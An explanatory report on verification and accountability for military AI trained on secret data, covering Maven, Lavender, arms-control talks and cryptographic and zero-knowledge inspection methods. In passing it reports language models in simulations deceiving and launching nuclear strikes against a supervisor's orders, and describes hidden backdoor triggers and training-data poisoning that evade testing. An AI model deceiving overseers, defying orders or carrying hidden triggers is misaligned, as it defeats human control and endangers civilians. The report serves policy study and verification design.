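# Verification and accountability for military AI systems trained on classified or unshared data

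## What military AI learns from secret data, and who can see it

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find vehicles in satellite images, sort intercepted messages, rank people by how closely they resemble known fighters, and answer analysts' questions. Much of this software is decision-support, meaning it proposes, ranks or describes targets for people who decide whether to attack. These systems learn from data that is often secret. Foreign governments and the public cannot inspect it, and often other offices of the same government cannot either.

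That secrecy hinders verification, in which one party to an agreement gathers evidence that another is complying. It also hinders accountability, the duty of a state, person or company to explain an outcome and bear its legal or other consequences. That outcome is usually a false positive, a civilian person or object wrongly identified as a military target.

### How a model learns from examples

An AI model is a large mathematical function. For example, it might take the pixels of a photograph and output a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly the picture matches the category "tank". The output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set by training rather than written by hand. A small model may have thousands of weights, and the largest have hundreds of billions or more.

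To train an image model, people first collect pictures and label each one "tank" or "not tank". The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. A formula called the loss turns the gap between each score and its label into a penalty. Under a common choice of formula, a picture that really does show a tank costs −ln(p) when the model gives it a score of p, so a score of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The software then calculates, for every weight, how the penalty would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

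new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss)

It repeats this over many batches of pictures until the penalty stops falling. Developers then count the errors on labeled pictures they kept out of training.

Labeling the data takes a lot of human work. By December 2017, people had labeled 150,000 images for the first training sets of Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI program, according to Wikipedia's article on the program.

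Training strengthens whatever pattern in the pixels happens to separate one set of pictures from the other, without supplying any concept of a tank. Suppose that every military truck in a collection stands on sand and every civilian truck stands on asphalt. The weights may end up tracking the ground instead of the truck, in which case a farmer's truck on sand gets a high score. A test on held-back pictures from the same collection will not expose the problem, because those pictures have the same pattern. Someone who could look through the training pictures might well predict the error before anyone fired. It would be hard to predict from the weights alone, which are a very long list of unlabeled numbers, and the test score alone would be falsely reassuring.

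People who can inspect the training data can also see what is missing from it, such as ambulances or snow, and find labeling mistakes that the model will repeat. They still cannot predict every error, because large models pick up patterns that nobody anticipated. But outsiders without access to the data can look for failures only by trial and error.

Users sometimes discover such gaps in the field. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes how soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather shifted and told the developers, who improved it. This worked because soldiers and developers took part in the same exercises, on a 90-day cycle of building and testing, an arrangement that foreign inspectors and judges don't have.

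### Four kinds of system

Object recognition is the simplest case. Project Maven's automated target recognition software finds possible targets in satellite images or live drone video and puts a yellow box around each on the user's screen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A typical error is a wrong label on a visible object, which a second analyst looking at the same picture has some chance of catching.

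Software that scores people is harder to check. The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system that +972 Magazine and Local Call described in April 2024. Their sources said it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The Israeli military disputes this and calls the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence. A photograph doesn't show whether someone belongs to an armed group, so the labels for training such a model have to come from earlier intelligence judgments, which are also secret and some of which will be wrong.

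Other systems combine many sources into a single picture from which users pick targets. The leading example, the Maven Smart System, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. "Maven" refers to the whole program, while the Maven Smart System is the software platform that draws on Maven's image recognition and much else. US Central Command's version used 179 data sources in 2024. In one interface, a user can select a detected object on a map, compare the aircraft or weapons available to strike it by distance, time and fuel, order the strike, and watch the result.

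CSIS reports that the platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, and estimates that it has about 80,000 users. Probasco found that in exercises, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS also writes that the platform can speed up targeting without loss of rigor, but gives no error rates to support this. Combining the feeds also makes errors harder to trace, because a bad entry in any one of them can end up in a combined picture that looks complete.

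Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the newest addition. They learn in much the same way, but nobody has to label the data. The model scores possible next words in a passage, and the word that actually follows serves as the label. In the Maven Smart System, they answer questions in ordinary language, process documents that users upload, and search for patterns across thousands of detections from the image models. Anthropic's Claude did this work at first. The Pentagon switched suppliers after a contract dispute, and its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September 2026 that Maven had moved to other models months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

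### Classified data and unshared data

All this material is classified, unshared or both. A state restricts classified data by law to people with a security clearance and a need to know. The holder of unshared data withholds it from others, such as allies, vendors, testers or another agency.

The Pentagon uses the label Impact Level 6 for networks that handle secret data and, semi-officially, Impact Level 7 for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026). The data centers for these systems are physically separate from unclassified networks, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that companies cannot quickly upgrade ordinary data centers to take on classified work. GenAI.mil, the chatbot platform that the Pentagon opened to its whole workforce in December 2025, is secure but unclassified, though what staff type into it is not shared with the public.

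Vendors also withhold information for commercial reasons. CSIS had to rely partly on unpublished Palantir documents to explain what the Maven Smart System does. Neither a security clearance nor a contract with Palantir would give access to both those documents and an intelligence archive, so anyone who wants to examine a system may need separate permission from the vendor and the government.

Ukraine shows that access to military data is largely a matter of government choice. Reuters reported in December 2024 that one Ukrainian system, OCHI, had gathered two million hours of drone video since 2022, which developers can use to train models. In January 2026 the defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine would set up a system for allies to train their own models on its combat data. Fedorov has also described the data as leverage in negotiations, so Ukraine has reason to keep control over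 who gets it. The footage comes from one war, with its own vehicles, seasons and terrain, so an ally's model that does well on it may do worse elsewhere.

### The plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defense official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data in secure facilities accredited for such material. According to a summary by The Decoder, a technology news site, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need a clearance to see any of it, and the first trials would use unclassified data. At the time of the report, commercial models on classified networks could process secret documents but were not trained on them.

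When a model reads a document, the text is part of the input for one session and the weights do not change. The system can refuse to fetch the document for a user who lacks the clearance. Training does change the weights, leaving traces of the document spread across an enormous set of numbers, and deleting the file does not remove them. Language models can sometimes repeat passages of their training text word for word, so the weights themselves need guarding, and a user cleared for one subject might draw out material about another. Training also makes later inquiries harder, because a log can list the documents a model read before it gave an answer, but no comparable list exists for what it absorbed in training.

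AFCEA, an association for people in military communications and intelligence, has published a description of how such tuning works. The model first trains on unclassified military text to learn the vocabulary and the format of a briefing. Then, on a system with no internet connection, it trains on selected libraries of classified material, such as information on the real capabilities of a rival's navy.

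Image-recognition systems have long learned from military imagery, so The Decoder overstates the plan's novelty when it presents it as the first time that sensitive intelligence would go directly into AI models. The claim may hold for American companies' general-purpose language models, but the Pentagon would not be the first to train a language model on such data. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had built a model resembling ChatGPT from a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. The developers wanted a system that could handle spoken Arabic dialects, which were scarce in commercial models' training data. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the military had begun using it. The people whose conversations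 were used had no say and have no way to check how the model interprets their words.

Since March 2026 the Pentagon has publicly announced deployment, which is different from training. Its May 2026 statement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names eight companies whose AI may run on Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, including OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. The statement does not mention training on classified data. The "government-tuned" models that arrived at the end of August are on GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform.

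Through a lawsuit, The Intercept obtained an OpenAI agreement of February 27, 2026 for classified networks. It includes a section headed "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". "Refinement" could mean further training, but the government blacked out the whole section, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). An earlier version defined mission models as models for national security uses with "minimal refusal rates", but OpenAI and the Pentagon say that version was a draft whose wording OpenAI rejected. It is not publicly known whether any company has begun to train on classified data.

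### Who sees what

The table shows what is typical for a system trained on secret data. It is based mainly on American practice, and individual programs differ. "Use records" are logs of what a system displayed and what people did with it.

| | Training data | Weights | Test results | Use records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military user | Rarely | No, works through an interface | Sometimes, in summary | Yes, for the user's own unit |
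| Vendor | Its own; military data only by contract and clearance | Yes, for its own model | Its own tests; the military's if shared | Rarely |
| Independent tester | Only if the military allows it | Seldom, though it may run the model | Yes, for its own tests | Seldom |
| Allies | What the owner releases | Seldom | Seldom | For shared operations, in part |
| Legislators | Rarely | No | On request, often behind closed doors | On request, often incomplete |
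| Rivals | No, short of espionage | No, short of espionage or capture | No | No |
| Victims | No | No | No | Only if an inquiry publishes them |

The vendor's row covers many companies, with at least 21 software and AI companies contributing to the Maven Smart System by Probasco's count. Palantir kept the rights to its core platform, while the government got the rights to the Maven-specific logic built on top, according to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) documents that model makers' 2025 contracts allowed them to receive benchmark datasets for military tasks and briefings on operations and threats. Yet when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a US strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

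The Maven Smart System can restrict data by a user's role and clearance, a feature that helped NATO members join a 2023 exercise. Allies can therefore work from the same map without seeing all the data behind it. This is useful in a coalition, but it does little to help an ally find out why the software marked a particular building.

Legislators and the public may struggle even to find out whom to ask. In November 2026, the Pentagon office that runs the platform, by then renamed the Super Intelligence Office, listed only two officials on its website, and spokespersons would not confirm who directed the Maven Smart System (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

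The groups in the table have different needs. Rival states that sign an agreement need evidence about each other's systems but won't hand over their own data or weights. A military checking its own systems has legal access to the files, but it must still decide how many false positives to tolerate, test for them before use, and notice when accuracy falls in the field. After a strike hits civilians, courts, legislators and survivors need to find out what the system displayed, who relied on it and who is accountable for the result.

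## Why arms control verification is hard for these systems

An arms control agreement limits which weapons its members may build or keep, or how they may use them. Rivals sign such agreements when each thinks it would be better off if both held back and expects to find out in time if the other cheats. Cheating is especially hard to detect with military AI, and how hard depends on what the agreement restricts.

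### What a rule would need as evidence

The most detailed proposals come from talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS drafted possible rules in its *Rolling text* (2025), which defines these systems as weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. Software such as Maven or Lavender falls outside that definition as long as a person decides whether to attack. The main international talks therefore leave out the decision-support systems that militaries already use every day.

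The table shows some rules that an agreement could contain. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed the rules on targeting people and on purely military objects in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The rules on human control and reliability follow the expert group's drafts, and the one on training data is hypothetical.

| What the rule covers | Example | Evidence a rival would need |
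|---|---|---|
| A class of weapon | No autonomous weapons that target people | Proof of what the software can recognize and attack |
| A use | Autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships | Records of what each weapon attacked, and why |
| Human control | Limits on the area, duration and number of attacks | The settings in force on each mission, and logs of what operators saw and did |
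| Reliability | The weapon identifies targets predictably and reliably | Test results from realistic conditions |
| Training data | No use of civilians' intercepted phone calls | The data itself, and proof that the weights came from that data and no other |

The state under inspection holds nearly all of the evidence needed for verification. Satellites can photograph launchers and airfields but not software settings. Even complete logs can show that an operator pressed a button to approve a strike without showing whether the operator had first looked at the evidence for the strike.

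The wording of a definition can make verification even harder. On the last day of the expert talks in September 2026, the chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", regardless of what its designers intended, according to a United Nations machine transcript. That stops a government from excusing a weapon by its stated purpose. But to show that its drone was not an autonomous weapon, a government would have to prove that the drone couldn't attack on its own under any settings, which is much more than showing how its crews normally use it.

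### What states agreed in Geneva

At their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on November 21, 2026, the convention's members decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The expert group will draft the text and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news site Jurist. Because the convention works by consensus, any member can block the result, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) points out.

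Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed immediately negotiating binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported this or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, already covers these weapons. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegate also said that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control. If every state did so, outsiders would have no common standard to check against. China called for a mandate that everyone could accept, but did not say there whether the rules should be binding.

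Magnus Løvold of Lex International, an advocacy group that favors a treaty, described the final night of the November conference in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At around 2 a.m., according to Løvold, the draft still called for states to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 the draft contained neither.

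Verification played little part in the dispute because the drafts included no way for one state to check another. Under the December 2025 text from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, each state would review the legality of its own weapons, test them itself and investigate its own incidents. States could exchange practices voluntarily, "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information". The ICRC wanted a stricter text, but neither of the provisions it asked states to add involved inspections. When the chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the final report in September, he listed what it covered, from the definition of the weapons to accountability, but did not mention verification. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated its understanding that nothing in the report required anyone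 to share source code or training data sets.

The July 2026 draft contained testable standards, including predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. On the last day of the September talks, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the deletion of clauses on predictable and reliable operation and a clause requiring humans to review AI-selected targets before a strike. The Washington Post broke the story, and Tan Jingjing (2026), writing in Chinese for Xinhua, and IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarized it. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Austria's delegate complained the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. The deleted clauses would still have left each state to police itself, but a later treaty could have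 attached inspections to them.

Non-binding declarations apply more broadly, to military AI in general, but they have the same gap. More than 50 states have endorsed a US-led political declaration from 2023, under which a state's own defense personnel should be able to audit the data sources and design of its systems. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, signed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

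### Why inspections are dangerous to allow

Russia and the United States may not want limits, but even a government that sincerely wanted them would have a reason to refuse inspectors. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this reason in a 2020 article on why arms control is so rare, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies it to AI.

Two rivals may both be better off with fewer weapons, but each will hold back only if it can tell that the other is doing the same. Satellites are sometimes enough to check this without on-site inspections. Otherwise, the inspected state must open sites where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side. The inspectors then learn more than they came to check, such as where the state's defenses are weak, and their government can use that knowledge in a later crisis or war.

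An agreement therefore needs inspections that go deep enough to expose cheating and stay shallow enough to be safe. Call the least access that would expose cheating *a*, and the most access that the inspected state can safely give *s*. A deal can hold only if

*a* ≤ *s*

When verifying compliance requires more transparency than a state can safely allow, an arms control deal fails even if both governments want it. Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in the struggle over Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War.

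Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later asked why the problem is worse for some technologies than others. They looked at how easily an observer can distinguish military from civilian use, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy or the armed forces. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely, which raises *a*. If forbidden work shares buildings and staff with everything else, each look exposes more unrelated secrets, which lowers *s*. In their comparison, as given by Daley, a missile silo is large, stays put and looks like nothing else, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets.

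Inspecting a secret training set can expose how its owner gathers intelligence. For example, one country might train a model to find another country's mobile missile launchers. If the other country's inspectors saw the training images, the sharpness of the images would show how good the satellites are, and their dates and locations would show when and where nobody was watching. The labels would show which launchers the model's owner had found and which decoys had fooled its analysts. If the set also included intercepted calls, it would show which phones or radio links the owner could listen to, and a label that only an informant could have confirmed might get that informant killed.

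The inspecting country could quickly use what it learned to repaint its launchers, change its radios and build more of the decoys that fooled the model. A missile still works after an inspector has counted it, but a recognition model may lose much of its value once an enemy has studied its training data. Inspectors from a neutral country would lower the risk, but the owner would still have to trust that nobody had recruited any of them or broken into their computers.

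Classified targeting data is easier to inspect than biotechnology in one respect, because it sits on military networks separate from most civilian business. But an archive of satellite images used for targeting may also serve early warning, navigation and the monitoring of other treaties. An inspector searching it for forbidden training data would also see material from that permitted work.

### Why software is hard to pin down

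Inspecting the finished model instead of its training data would avoid some of these risks, but a model is hard to count, keep fixed and test.

Copying an AI model takes almost no time or money. A model with 200 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive, and a model that runs on a small drone is far smaller. Nuclear treaties could limit the number of launchers because each one was a large object that took time and money to build. A limit on the number of copies of a model would do little to restrict a state, and a state that deleted a forbidden model in front of inspectors could not prove that it had kept no other copy.

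Developers can also retrain a model after inspectors leave. Militaries routinely retrain models for legitimate reasons, as the 18th Airborne Corps did when bad weather caused errors. An agreement that froze every model would be easier to verify, but it would block such repairs. A cryptographic fingerprint of the model file can show that the weights have changed, but not whether the change made the model safer or adapted it to a forbidden use.

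Inspectors often can't see the difference between a permitted system and a forbidden one. Two drones might have the same airframe, camera and model weights, but only one needs an operator's approval to attack. The only difference may be a setting, which a technician could change back after an inspection. Likewise, software that finds trucks in satellite images can help plan a relief convoy or choose bombing targets.

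Inspectors could avoid looking inside the model at all and simply test what it does. They would show it pictures and record its answers. The trouble is how little a clean record proves. Suppose a model makes no mistakes in *n* tests, and that the tests are a random sample of what it will meet in use. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

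*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 answers without an error, inspectors could be 95% confident only that the system's error rate was below about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it would make about 1,000 mistakes while scanning a million objects.

Inspectors would rarely have a random sample of the conditions in which a model will be used. The state under inspection knows most about where and how it will use the model, and it has good reason to keep that secret. Even that state may not fully know these conditions, because the next war could take place in another climate against an enemy with new equipment.

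The formula also assumes that errors occur by chance, but a cheater could train a model to misbehave only when a particular signal appears in its input. If the signal were a black-and-white patch of 10 by 10 pixels, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Researchers have repeatedly built models with hidden behaviors of this general kind, and some of those behaviors survived later safety training.

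Testing can also give away secrets. Someone who can run enough images through a model can work out which paint scheme or decoy will fool it, so the owner will want to limit the number of tests. But fewer tests provide a weaker guarantee. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security therefore applies even when inspectors haven't asked to see the data or the weights.

Behavioral tests are still useful for some rules. If an agreement required a model to recognize ambulances, a few hundred pictures could expose a serious failure, and one clear failure would prove a violation. Tests work much less well for a rule that a system must never be able to do something, which is the kind of rule a capability-based definition produces.

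### What physical weapons made easier

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem with two Soviet missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25. The two looked the same from the outside but carried different warhead configurations, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads.

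The neutron reading balanced assurance and security very well because it showed which missile was present without requiring the Soviet Union to hand over its warhead designs. The neutrons also came from the weapon's own nuclear material, so new paint or false paperwork would not change them. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. A permitted model and a forbidden one are both long lists of numbers, and Fujimoto and Benz write that methods for interpreting those numbers have not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Cryptographers are trying to build a comparable tool that would prove one fact about a file while hiding the rest.

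Even with good instruments, governments must decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some cases would require an on-site inspection. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley stresses that both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty was tolerable, and that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and treaty language. They failed to agree on a full ban, and later that year signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but still allowed them underground.

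The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty was an achievement, but it left out underground tests, because verifying a ban on them would have called for intrusive inspections. States could take the same approach to military AI by restricting only what they can observe from a distance, which would leave training data, weights and settings unregulated.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and still has no standing body to verify compliance. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a large secret biological weapons program for years. Fujimoto and Benz attribute the lack of verification to the number of companies and governments involved, the worldwide spread of research skills and the fact that biology has both civilian and military uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible, changes fast and has complicated supply chains.

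The comparison with biological weapons has limits. Daley notes that talks on a biological inspection protocol also broke down over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. The technology made those disputes harder to settle, but negotiators might still have reached a different result. A targeting model is also easier to identify as military than a fermenter in one respect, because no ordinary business needs a large labeled collection of a rival's missile launchers. Such a dataset would be strong evidence of military purpose if an inspector could see it. But possessing it would not violate an agreement unless the agreement banned it, and the owner would still have every reason to refuse access.

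### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Improvements in monitoring might seem certain to help. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that they can also make an agreement less likely, through a feedback loop:

1. A state fears that inspectors will learn its secrets, so it restricts what they may see.
2. The restrictions leave its rival less certain that it is complying.
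3. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital point to that uncertainty and demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive inspections, which increases the original fear of spying.

AI speeds up the extraction of secrets from inspection data, because a program that can spot a violation in the data can also find other sensitive information. Even a summary of when certain computers were busy might reveal a laboratory's schedule if analysts combine it with satellite images, hiring records and power use. The inspecting state can also store the data and analyze it with better software years later. A cautious government will therefore judge each disclosure by what future AI might extract from it.

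The test-ban debates offer a precedent for the political decision about how much verification is enough. A state can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but how well this would work depended on the geology, the construction and whatever other signs the cheater left behind. Opponents of a ban used the assumptions most favorable to cheating and argued that any remaining chance of evasion was too much. Supporters stressed how hard the technique would be to carry out. Nancy Gallagher, the historian of these disputes, concluded that technical capability alone never determined what counted as adequate verification.

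Daley's example is an agreement in which the United States and China would declare very large training runs. Such runs need data centers full of advanced chips, which use a lot of power and are hard to hide. Daley does not discuss targeting models. Many of them need no such facility, and the loop would probably be worse for them. Suppose a state published only a summary of its model's test results. A rival could not tell whether the tests had included hospitals, or the rival's own vehicles and terrain. Skeptical legislators would say the state could be hiding anything and ask for the pictures, which are what the state most wants to keep secret.

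No AI agreement exists to test this argument against, but the INF inspections suggest that a narrow, well-designed measurement can interrupt the loop. Daley similarly proposes that inspection systems separate information about compliance from everything else, and that the inspected state be able to check what those systems recorded and kept. Daley also wants rivals to test the methods together before their negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists did that work for the comprehensive nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which is far too slow for AI. Daley expects these measures to slow the loop without breaking it, and calls it conjecture whether monitoring can keep the compliance signal separate from secrets that a determined state is trying to extract.

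### Whether narrower limits could work

In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Fujimoto and Benz, of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, argue that arms control is unprepared for advanced models in warfare and that AI researchers must take a leading role in fixing this. They point to simulated crises in which language models played political or military leaders. In a 2024 experiment, all five models tested escalated conflicts, sometimes abruptly. A 2025 study of twelve newer models found cases of deception and nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

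No current method seems able to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation, because finite testing can prove so little. If militaries deployed such models today, satellites could still count missile silos, so the claim that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced goes too far. Simulations of strategic decisions are also weak evidence about image recognition, where a model may mistake a farmer's truck for a military one without making any strategic decision.

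Fujimoto and Benz want governments to agree on which components inspectors could see, such as weights, code, training data or logs. They also suggest limits on the computing power used for military AI. That proposal depends on their guess that computing power tracks danger more closely in military systems than in AI generally, which they say still needs testing. The guess looks doubtful for target recognition, because a model small enough to run on a drone can still pick out the wrong person. Fujimoto and Benz also mention confidence-building measures, in which rivals share information to reduce the risk of war without accepting any limits. These may be easier to agree on because no state has to prove full compliance, but a state can choose to share only information that makes it look good.

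Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compared past attempts to control weapons in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They concluded that a ban on all military AI was infeasible but that limits on particular uses might succeed. Limits are more likely to succeed when a weapon offers little military advantage or seems especially horrible, when it is clear what is forbidden, and when states can tell whether others are complying.

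The history of arms control supports this more selective view. The 1963 treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere without solving the problem of underground testing. An AI agreement could likewise limit things that outsiders can observe, such as a weapon's physical features, and leave the model's inner workings alone. Fujimoto and Benz's strongest point, that nobody can verify how a model will decide, would not rule out such limits.

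A limit on the size or range of autonomous drones would not protect a family if a decision-support system wrongly marked their house as a command post, an officer approved the strike and a conventional aircraft carried it out. Rivals could see the ruins from space, but they could not see whether the cause was a mislabeled training picture, an outdated map or a careless officer. A rule meant to prevent that kind of error would have to cover the data, the weights or the settings, which are the hardest things for one state to let another examine.

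## Ways to check a model without revealing its training data

Nuclear weapons inspectors face a similar problem, because a measurement detailed enough to expose a fake warhead also reveals the design of a real one. Physicists and cryptographers have found partial solutions, and many proposals for checking secret AI models use the same ideas.

### How to inspect a warhead without seeing it

Counting missile silos, submarines and bombers was enough to verify treaties that limited deployed weapons, but a treaty that also covered stored warheads would need a test to confirm that each one is real. Otherwise a state could hand over fakes for destruction and keep the real ones.

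One solution is an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures a warhead, runs an agreed test on the reading and shows only a green or red light. The host state has to trust that the instrument won't leak the reading, and the inspectors have to trust that nobody has rigged it to show green. Both are hard to establish for a complicated electronic device, especially if the host keeps it between inspections.

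The instrument can test for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare the object with a template, which is a warhead that the inspectors already accept as genuine. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, a 2012 conference paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, points out that attribute tests are easier to fool, because the host knows the thresholds and can work out which fakes will pass. A template test is stricter, but it depends on the complete secret signature of a real warhead.

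The same researchers' 2014 *Nature* paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposes a way to avoid this problem. The protocol never records the secret signature, so nobody has to hide it afterwards.

The conference paper uses marbles to explain zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Alice wants to prove to Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that each pair matches. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If both buckets now hold 771 marbles, the bags were equal, but Bob can't tell whether each bag held 40 or 400. If Alice had prepared one unequal pair to disguise unequal bags, Bob would have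 had a 90% chance of catching it.

In the warhead version, a beam of neutrons passes through the object and makes bubbles in detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the bubbles would form a picture of the object's secret design. To prevent this, the host privately adds bubbles to each detector beforehand. If a detector would record 1,200 bubbles with nothing in the beam's path and 500 with the reference warhead there, the host preloads it with 700. Behind a genuine warhead, every detector ends up with about 1,200, and the inspectors see a flat image with random noise.

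A host could try to cheat by preloading some detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors decide at random which set of detectors goes behind which object. Suppose that there are ten objects, the real reference and nine fakes, and that the host has prepared a matching set for each. The fakes pass if the inspectors happen to put the right set behind the reference, which has a 1 in 10 chance. Otherwise the mismatch has to slip past the measurement. If the chance of that is also 1 in 10, the host gets away with it with probability

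0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) gives this figure for one round, and further rounds reduce it. With one suspect object, the inspectors' confidence rises from 50% after one round to 95% after five, according to slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015). Cheating also risks exposing the host's secrets, because a mismatch can leave a partial image of the real warhead.

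Philippe and colleagues tried the method on stacks of aluminum and steel cubes. A stack identical to the reference gave a flat image, and three altered stacks were easy to spot. The fourth, which replaced one steel cube with an aluminum one, caused a difference that noise alone would produce about 1.3% of the time, so it called for a stricter criterion or more tests. The experiment used one viewing angle, one beam energy and no nuclear material. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a variant that scrambles the signal with a mask whose composition the inspectors don't know.

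This shows only that the objects match the reference. Inspectors need a separate reason to believe the reference is genuine, so Philippe and colleagues suggest that they choose it from a missile in active service, where a state is unlikely to keep a fake.

### AI has no reference warhead

To get a genuine warhead to compare others against, inspectors could take one from a missile in service, which almost certainly carries a real warhead. The closest equivalent for AI would be a copy of a model that inspectors took from a weapon in service. Comparing two model files is much easier than comparing two warheads, but a drone in service may well carry a forbidden model. A match would therefore show that two models were the same, but not that either was allowed.

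Two states could study one model together in depth and adopt it as their reference, but that study would reveal to the inspecting state what the owner wanted to hide. Most methods for AI are therefore closer to attribute tests, which are meant to prove one agreed fact about a hidden file. An owner who knows the test in advance can prepare for it.

### Commitments and random samples

The owner first publishes a commitment so that the checker can detect if files are swapped partway through. A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a file's content without revealing it. The owner computes this fingerprint, typically 256 bits long, by running the file and a secret random number through a public formula. Changing even one pixel of an image changes the fingerprint, and there is no known practical way to find two files with the same one. The random number stops a rival from guessing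 a likely file and checking whether its fingerprint matches.

A commitment proves that the file the owner uses later is the one they committed to earlier, but it does not prove anything about the file's contents.

The owner of a large dataset can commit to it in a way that lets them reveal single records while keeping the others hidden. The owner fingerprints every record, then fingerprints those fingerprints in pairs, and so on until one remains, which the owner publishes. To reveal one record out of a million, the owner shows that record and about 20 fingerprints that link it to the published one.

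For example, suppose that an agreement bans training on civilians' intercepted phone calls, and a state commits to a dataset of one million transcripts. Only then does the checker draw *k* of them at random. If a share *f* of the transcripts is forbidden, each draw misses with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If 1% of a million training transcripts are forbidden, 300 random draws will find at least one about 95% of the time. The number of draws needed hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so sampling takes little work even when the dataset is large. But it is bad at finding rare violations. If only 100 of the million transcripts were forbidden, 300 draws would have a 3% chance of finding one, and reaching 95% would take about 30,000 draws. Rare violations can matter because a few hundred records could be enough to plant a hidden trigger in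 a model.

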